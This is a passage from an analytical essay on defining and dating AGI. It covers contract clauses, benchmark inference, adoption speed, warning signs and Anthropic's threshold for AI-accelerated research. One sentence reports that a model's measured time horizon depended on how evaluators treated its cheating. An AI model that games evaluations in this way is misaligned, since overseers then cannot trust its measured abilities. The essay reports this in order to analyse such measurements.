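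He also resists the label because, if people call today's AI AGI and life goes on much as before, they may expect little from a machine that really can do almost everything. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, has the opposite worry, that announcing AGI makes it sound as though the world will change overnight. Both worries are about the effects of using the word, not about whether it applies.

### When AGI had a price

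From 2019 until April 2026, one agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave legal effect to a finding that AGI had been achieved. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat explains that OpenAI's board could end those rights by declaring, on its own, that the company had achieved AGI. The original text isn't public, though journalists have reported on parts of it, including the $100 billion in profits. Whatever the definition was, OpenAI had the power to decide whether it had been met and would gain from deciding that it had.

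OpenAI and Microsoft changed this in October 2025. They announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel" (quoted in TechRadar). Under the terms described in Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. It could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in any case, including models that came after AGI.

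In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged, but they dropped both on 27 April. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Tetlock recommends a panel of this kind for questions that depend on a disputed word. But the panel still has to decide what the word means, and its decision could be worth a lot of money. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion a year (an invented figure) and the disputed period lasted 32 months. Choosing the stricter threshold over the looser one would then cost OpenAI another $16 billion. Using fixed dates instead would avoid a dispute over the threshold.

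natlikethat takes the change as a sign that the industry is dismantling the idea of AGI. It is weak evidence for that. Contracts are full of vague words such as "reasonable", which courts manage to apply, and the companies renegotiated exclusivity at the same time, so AGI may not have been what mattered most to them. Nor did the panel ever rule on a declaration, so nobody knows whether its members could have agreed. What the change does suggest is that two companies with unusually good information didn't want to rely on a finding of AGI. If both had expected the arrival to be obvious to everyone, they would have had less reason to avoid one, though they might still have wanted a date they could plan around.

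It also meant that September's announcements required no evidence. Ten months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI would have needed evidence to persuade it, but by September Brockman could say that AGI had come and nobody had the authority to make him explain what he meant. When a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

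### What a passed test can show

If somebody had asked, Brockman could have pointed to Astra's results, but it isn't obvious that any set of test results can show general intelligence.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and gives the next reply in it. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would talk as well as a person.

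Roitblat applies the point to tests in general. Suppose a machine with general intelligence would pass a certain test. Concluding that a machine has general intelligence because it passed is invalid, an error logicians call affirming the consequent, since a machine without general intelligence could pass too.

His best example concerns pronouns. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A well-known test uses pairs like this because its designers thought that choosing the right meaning required common sense. But a program might have learned only that "feared" goes more often with councilmen and "advocated" with demonstrators. Ten models scored above 85 per cent on a later version of the test, but the scores don't show how they did it.

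Roitblat adds that tests designed for people can lose their meaning when a machine takes them. A large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in a child because children who pick up many words tend to be good at other things too. A language model has whatever vocabulary its designers gave it. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose ten abilities come from a theory about how human test scores correlate.

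He is right that the inference isn't valid as a piece of logic, but neither is most of the reasoning in science. Scientists ask how likely a result would be on each of the rival explanations:

odds after the test = odds before × Pr[pass | general method] / Pr[pass | narrow method]

Suppose we start by thinking that a system is 100 times as likely to be using a narrow method, such as memorised answers, as a general one. On familiar tasks either method succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so a pass is not evidence for either one, as Roitblat says. On tasks unlike anything in training, the general method still succeeds 80 per cent of the time but the narrow one only 10 per cent, so each pass multiplies the odds of a general method by 8. After three passes the odds have risen by a factor of 512, from 1 to 100 to about 5 to 1.

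Long, varied tests also rule out Block's machine in practice. If the judge makes 20 remarks and has 1,000 sensible choices each time, the programmers must prepare for 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. The machine is logically possible, which is all Block needed, but we don't have to take it seriously as an explanation when a real system passes such a test.

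The odds multiply like this only if the tasks differ so much that a trick for one is no help with the next. ARC Prize's 135 games all have the same format and predictable rules. A system could win every game by being very good at working out small, predictable worlds, even if it was good at little else, and another hundred wins wouldn't count against that explanation. Success at different kinds of tasks would be evidence against it, such as the office work that Epoch AI tried to hand over, but Astra didn't reach the standard for an employee on any of that work. Together, the two results are consistent with an ability that goes well beyond memorised answers but is much narrower than a human's.

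Researchers can also watch how a system works. ARC Prize found in May that earlier models sometimes beat a level without learning the game, and couldn't carry over what had worked. In a later trial, ARC Prize let Astra write its own software. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote a second program to compare its predictions with what happened. A system retrieving stored answers would not need the second program. Roitblat himself calls for experiments that test whether a competence is general, so he and the people who design such tests may disagree less than it seems.

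How much the method matters depends on what one means by AGI. If AGI requires self-understanding, as it does for Goertzel, good behaviour may never be enough. If AGI is a matter of performance, Block's toaster would qualify if it could do every job, and the method matters only as a guide to how a system will do on untested tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI is here confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. That worry is about untested tasks, so more testing can answer it.

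### Facts, definitions or interests

The people who argued in September mostly accepted the same results. They applied different standards to them, or none.

| Who | Standard for AGI | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, with the first large language models |
| Forrester | Builds tools, teaches itself, collaborates | Yes, just barely |
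| Brockman | None stated | Yes, perhaps with Astra |
| Huang | A $1 billion company (March); none stated (September) | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not claimed |
| Walsh | All human cognitive capabilities | Very doubtful |
| Johnson | No definition is stable enough | Not on the public evidence |

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds is true or false, and so is a claim that Astra could do eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. OpenAI would presumably dispute the lack of a creative spark. But even if all these questions were settled, Agüera y Arcas would still say that AGI had arrived, and Walsh would say it hadn't if a single trivial failure turned up.

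Commercial interests explain some of the rest. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion of shares in its customers. Huang gave one reason for declaring AGI in March and a different one in September, as one would expect if he wanted to declare it before he had a reason, though he could still be right. Not everyone at OpenAI wanted to use the term. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, and the company's official launch posts didn't use it. The contract can't have been Brockman's motive, since declaring AGI no longer saved OpenAI any money.

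Unlike Huang, investors profit more from being right than from being believed. On the first day of trading after his post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while shares in CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a useful signal. He prefers real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. They hardly moved in response to Astra. Another study found that long-term yields on US government debt had fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. So investors weren't expecting explosive economic growth. That would be evidence against AGI having arrived if Todd is right about its effects, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to arrive without causing such growth.

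### Dating AGI in hindsight

Brockman suggested that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra. Historians usually can't rerun the events they study, but if OpenAI keeps Astra and the software around it, researchers in 2036 can give it tests that nobody had thought of in 2026. They could also find out whether Walsh lost his bet.

They would also have to decide whether they were dating a model or the whole system built around it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, long after training had ended. Huxiu argues that ability belongs to the whole system, including its memory, its tools and what people permit it to do, and that AGI may form gradually as people connect these parts. If so, the first AGI could be an old model with new software, and it could arrive in an update that hardly anyone notices.

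People can agree on all the facts, and on the concept too, and still not find a date. The historian Thomas Kuhn made this point about oxygen. Carl Scheele produced the gas in the early 1770s. Joseph Priestley produced it in 1774 but took it for a kind of ordinary air. Antoine Lavoisier worked out by 1777 that it was a distinct gas. Chemists now know what oxygen is and what each of the three did. They can place its discovery in the 1770s, but there is still no good answer to which day it happened.

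Agreement about AGI may turn out like that, or people may simply settle on a date. If they use the word as Agüera y Arcas does, AGI will have arrived with the early language models. If they adopt ARC Prize's definition, it will probably have arrived after 2026. They may also choose a date because it is easy to remember, such as that of a launch that ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler noticed that Brockman and Altman were already trying to frame the moment in hindsight, and doubted that there would be a single moment when everything changed.

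In 2030, somebody could check Brockman's forecast by asking a few hundred historians and AI researchers to name the first AGI, without giving them a list. If most named a model from 2026, he would have been right about how people came to use the term "AGI", though they might have picked that model because OpenAI told them it was AGI.

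## Whether anyone needs a date of arrival

How precise a word must be depends on what it is used for. "Winter" is precise enough for deciding when to buy a coat, but not for setting the end of a lease. OpenAI and Microsoft needed the lease's kind of precision while money depended on AGI, and in April 2026 they switched to fixed dates. A student choosing a career may only need to know the decade in which AGI will arrive.

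A date is useful only if a different date would lead people to act differently. Suppose a government needs five years to set up a retraining programme. The government can wait until 2040 to start if AGI comes in 2045, but must start by 2028 if AGI comes in 2033. If AGI comes in 2029, the programme will be late anyway, and the government should choose something quicker. The government doesn't need to know the day or month to make any of these decisions, but an eight-year error due to how AGI is defined could lead it to choose wrongly.

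### A declaration that calls for no action

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that even knowing the right year would help. In their AI Snake Oil essay, they write that a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event". A business or regulator that already has a sensible plan should not change it because of the announcement.

Their main reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Before a capable machine affects the economy, companies have to turn it into products, train their staff and reorganise the work, and governments have to settle the rules. With electricity, computers and the internet this took decades. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year, and was remarkable for how long it lasted. They write that steam power had already been invented in the Roman Empire, but did not lead to an industrial revolution there.

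Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. That failure gives hospitals good reason to be slow to trust similar tools.

They apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they think a country gains more by using AI widely than by inventing it first. In 2025 China was close behind the United States in models but further behind in cloud computing and workforce training, which an announcement of AGI would not change. They also think safety depends on what people allow a system to do. For example, a firm that gives an AI control of its bank account takes a risk whether or not anyone calls the AI an AGI.

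This is a good argument against reacting to an announcement, but a weaker one against reacting to a new ability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Slow adoption offers little protection, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

The argument has also changed since 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects. But they call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and want serious reform of institutions. In medicine, for example, clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs, so they ask whether simulation or different rules could make testing faster. If such reforms succeed, slow adoption will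 give people less time to adjust than Kapoor and Narayanan originally suggested.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of self-improvement. So far it can't, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that there will be no moment when AGI is obviously close. He disagrees with people who conclude from the uncertainty about AGI that they can wait for such a moment to start preparing. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time.

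Yudkowsky thinks the students were less afraid of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that only a working AGI will have this effect, because people will always be able to dispute earlier signs.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to warn us that AGI is close either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky accepts that "fifty years" is sometimes correct, but he argues that experts say it whenever they can't see how to do something, and they may still be unable to see how two years before it happens.

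We can't infer from two famous surprises how often experts are surprised. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi knew three months beforehand what was coming, because by then he had seen all the results. So there may be good evidence that AGI is near, but only a few people may have it.

One reply to the essay compares the forecaster's position to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears. If AGI had a constant 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, a good forecaster would keep saying "about 20 years" until it came. Preparations that take five years would have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent chance of being late. Waiting ten years for a clearer sign before starting them would reveal nothing about the remaining wait, and would raise that chance to 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54 per cent.

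AI research gives more warning than a die, but events since 2017 mostly support Yudkowsky's claim about alarms. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI achieved them, but people still did not generally agree that AGI was close. The announcements of September 2026 started an argument and hardly moved interest rates. This also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a declaration of AGI gives people nothing to act on.

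People can still act on a disputed sign. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. According to another reply to Yudkowsky's essay, people may obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. On this view, it might help to choose a sign in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one, and rehearse the response.

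Early preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as having experts in government who can test AI systems. Security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait until economists observe the displacement, provided that governments have already built the means to deliver that help, which takes years.

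### Multiweek projects and half of AI research

Sarma and colleagues want planners to ask how to prepare for a range of futures, and to change their plans when they observe certain triggers. Their two triggers are AI completing multiweek software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are much more specific than "AGI", but neither passes the clarity test.

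For software projects, the clairvoyant would have to ask how often the AI must succeed and whose weeks of work count. The answers already matter, since the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from less than two working days to more than six working weeks, depending on how the evaluators treated cheating.

"Half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks, the hours or the spending. Suppose researchers spend 24 hours a week writing code and 16 choosing experiments, and AI then takes over all the coding. AI has automated 60 per cent of their old working week, but if they now spend all 40 hours choosing experiments, it does none of the work in their new week. As with economically valuable work, a forecaster could remove this ambiguity by measuring against the tasks of a stated year.

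The triggers also leave out what the research achieves. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its old pace. They also warn against tying automatic responses to their indicators, because people dispute what a threshold means when it is crossed, and nobody can fully foresee the circumstances that determine the right response. That is sensible, but a trigger that requires no response is easier to ignore, as Yudkowsky would expect.

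### A threshold that a company says it has met

AI developers have written thresholds into their own safety policies. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, to meet this threshold the company must observe or expect its AI's overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from, for example, faster growth in computing power.

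The threshold is numerical and doesn't mention AGI, yet people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. Outsiders didn't learn how close the estimate was to two until November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic said next, in the documents for its newest model and in a filing for its share sale.

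| Date in 2026 | Who | Had Anthropic met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Not yet |
| August | Anthropic, in private | Probably not, but plausible |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly, with the July models |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently yes |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its newest model | Not by this model, though uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its share filing | Yes, given what it expects from future models |

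The last two rows are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's whole rate of progress. But the clairvoyant would still have to ask how much AI help counts as "much", how to measure overall capabilities, and who decides what is plausible. The threshold also lies well inside the margin of error of METR's estimate of the speed-up. Even so, the proposed dates in this dispute are only about four months apart, while those for AGI can be years apart. This threshold comes closer to passing the clarity test than the RAND triggers do, and it measures the results of research rather than the share of research that AI does.

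Doubling the pace of AI progress also requires automating much more than half of AI research. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the same staff can do 1/(1 − *f*) times as much research, so automating half the work doubles their speed. Cotra estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, which means automating 90 per cent. The arithmetic is crude, but if Anthropic really has doubled its pace mainly because of AI, it has probably passed RAND's 50 per cent mark already. Governments that follow RAND's advice should then be revising any plans that assume AGI is decades away.

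The threshold covers only one company, which wrote the policy and judges whether it has met the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among recent changes to the policy. Outsiders can't easily check the company's conclusion because it redacted parts of METR's assessment. The measurements also concern well-specified tasks, so they provide little evidence of whether AI is getting better at judgement.

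### When AGI becomes an engineering project

Levin and Maas suggested in 2020 that people should ask when AI research will reach the "runway", the point from which a huge, well-funded project could finish AGI within a few years. Their example is the atomic bomb. Even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably would not have had one by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 physicists had done so, and large numbers of people could work on enriching uranium, shaping explosives and other tasks at the same time.

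They propose six signs that AI research has reached this stage:

- researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved them all;
- they can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent;
- there are several ways around each likely obstacle;
- experiments give quick results;
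- laboratories and governments start behaving as if AGI were within reach.

Governments have a particular reason to care about the stage when a state believes it can reach AGI quickly. That state will suspect that its rivals can too, and may start a crash programme before anyone is sure the science is ready. International agreements on AI could then collapse years before anyone builds an AGI.

The proposal fails the clarity test by a wider margin than the other two. Levin and Maas admit that their criteria are vague, and argue that fully precise ones would already reveal how close AGI was. The question also uses the word "AGI", so every dispute about what AGI is applies to it too. And if nobody launches the project, we may not know even in hindsight whether it would have worked.

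The last sign is the easiest to turn into a clear question. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of the US economy a year, which would have been roughly $80 billion in 2020. A forecaster could ask when a government's published budget will first allocate that share of the economy to a single AI programme. But governments can be wrong, and the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what would now be called AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it. Companies could also reach that level of spending before governments do. Levin and Maas thought a project on this scale would be beyond private firms, but Nvidia's investment in OpenAI alone was more than a third of the $80 billion.

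The proposal also leaves out the possibility that a single cheap discovery completes AGI with no runway. Levin and Maas accept that in this case the first sign would be AGI itself.

### What a sceptic should watch

Someone who thinks no current research leads to AGI can ignore announcements and most benchmark records, but still has a good deal to watch. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits should concentrate on governing narrow AI, avoid over-preparing, and support a variety of research approaches.

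Thresholds for specific dangers come first, because they don't depend on AGI. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and a system could cross it without being able to learn a job or choose its own problems. AI that completes multiweek software projects also matters to a sceptic who employs programmers or defends computer networks. Completing such projects is weaker evidence about AGI, since computers can check much of the work.

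The automation of AI research matters more to the sceptics' position than RAND's summary implies. According to RAND, these sceptics think it is premature to ask how fast AI will improve itself until somebody has found a new approach. But AI that does research could help to find that approach, so "no current research leads to AGI" might be true one year and false the next. A sceptic can reasonably reply that faster progress on well-specified tasks won't produce a new idea. In that case, open-ended research is the thing to watch, and the sceptics' premise would look much weaker if expert reviewers started to accept the papers they now reject.

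The list of sub-problems is the most relevant of the runway signs. A sceptic like Roitblat expects that nobody can write such a list, because the missing insights are unknown. Heavy spending would persuade him less, since investors may be funding the wrong method.

Sceptics can also set their own trigger. At a conference before 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said that no system would reach 80 per cent on the test of ambiguous pronouns. The best score was then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within a few months a system had reached about 70.

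Anyone who is sure that current research won't lead to AGI should be able to answer the same question now, with a date and a scoring rule. They might predict, for example, that by the end of 2028 no AI will have chosen its own research question and written a paper on it that a named journal accepted without its reviewers knowing who wrote it.
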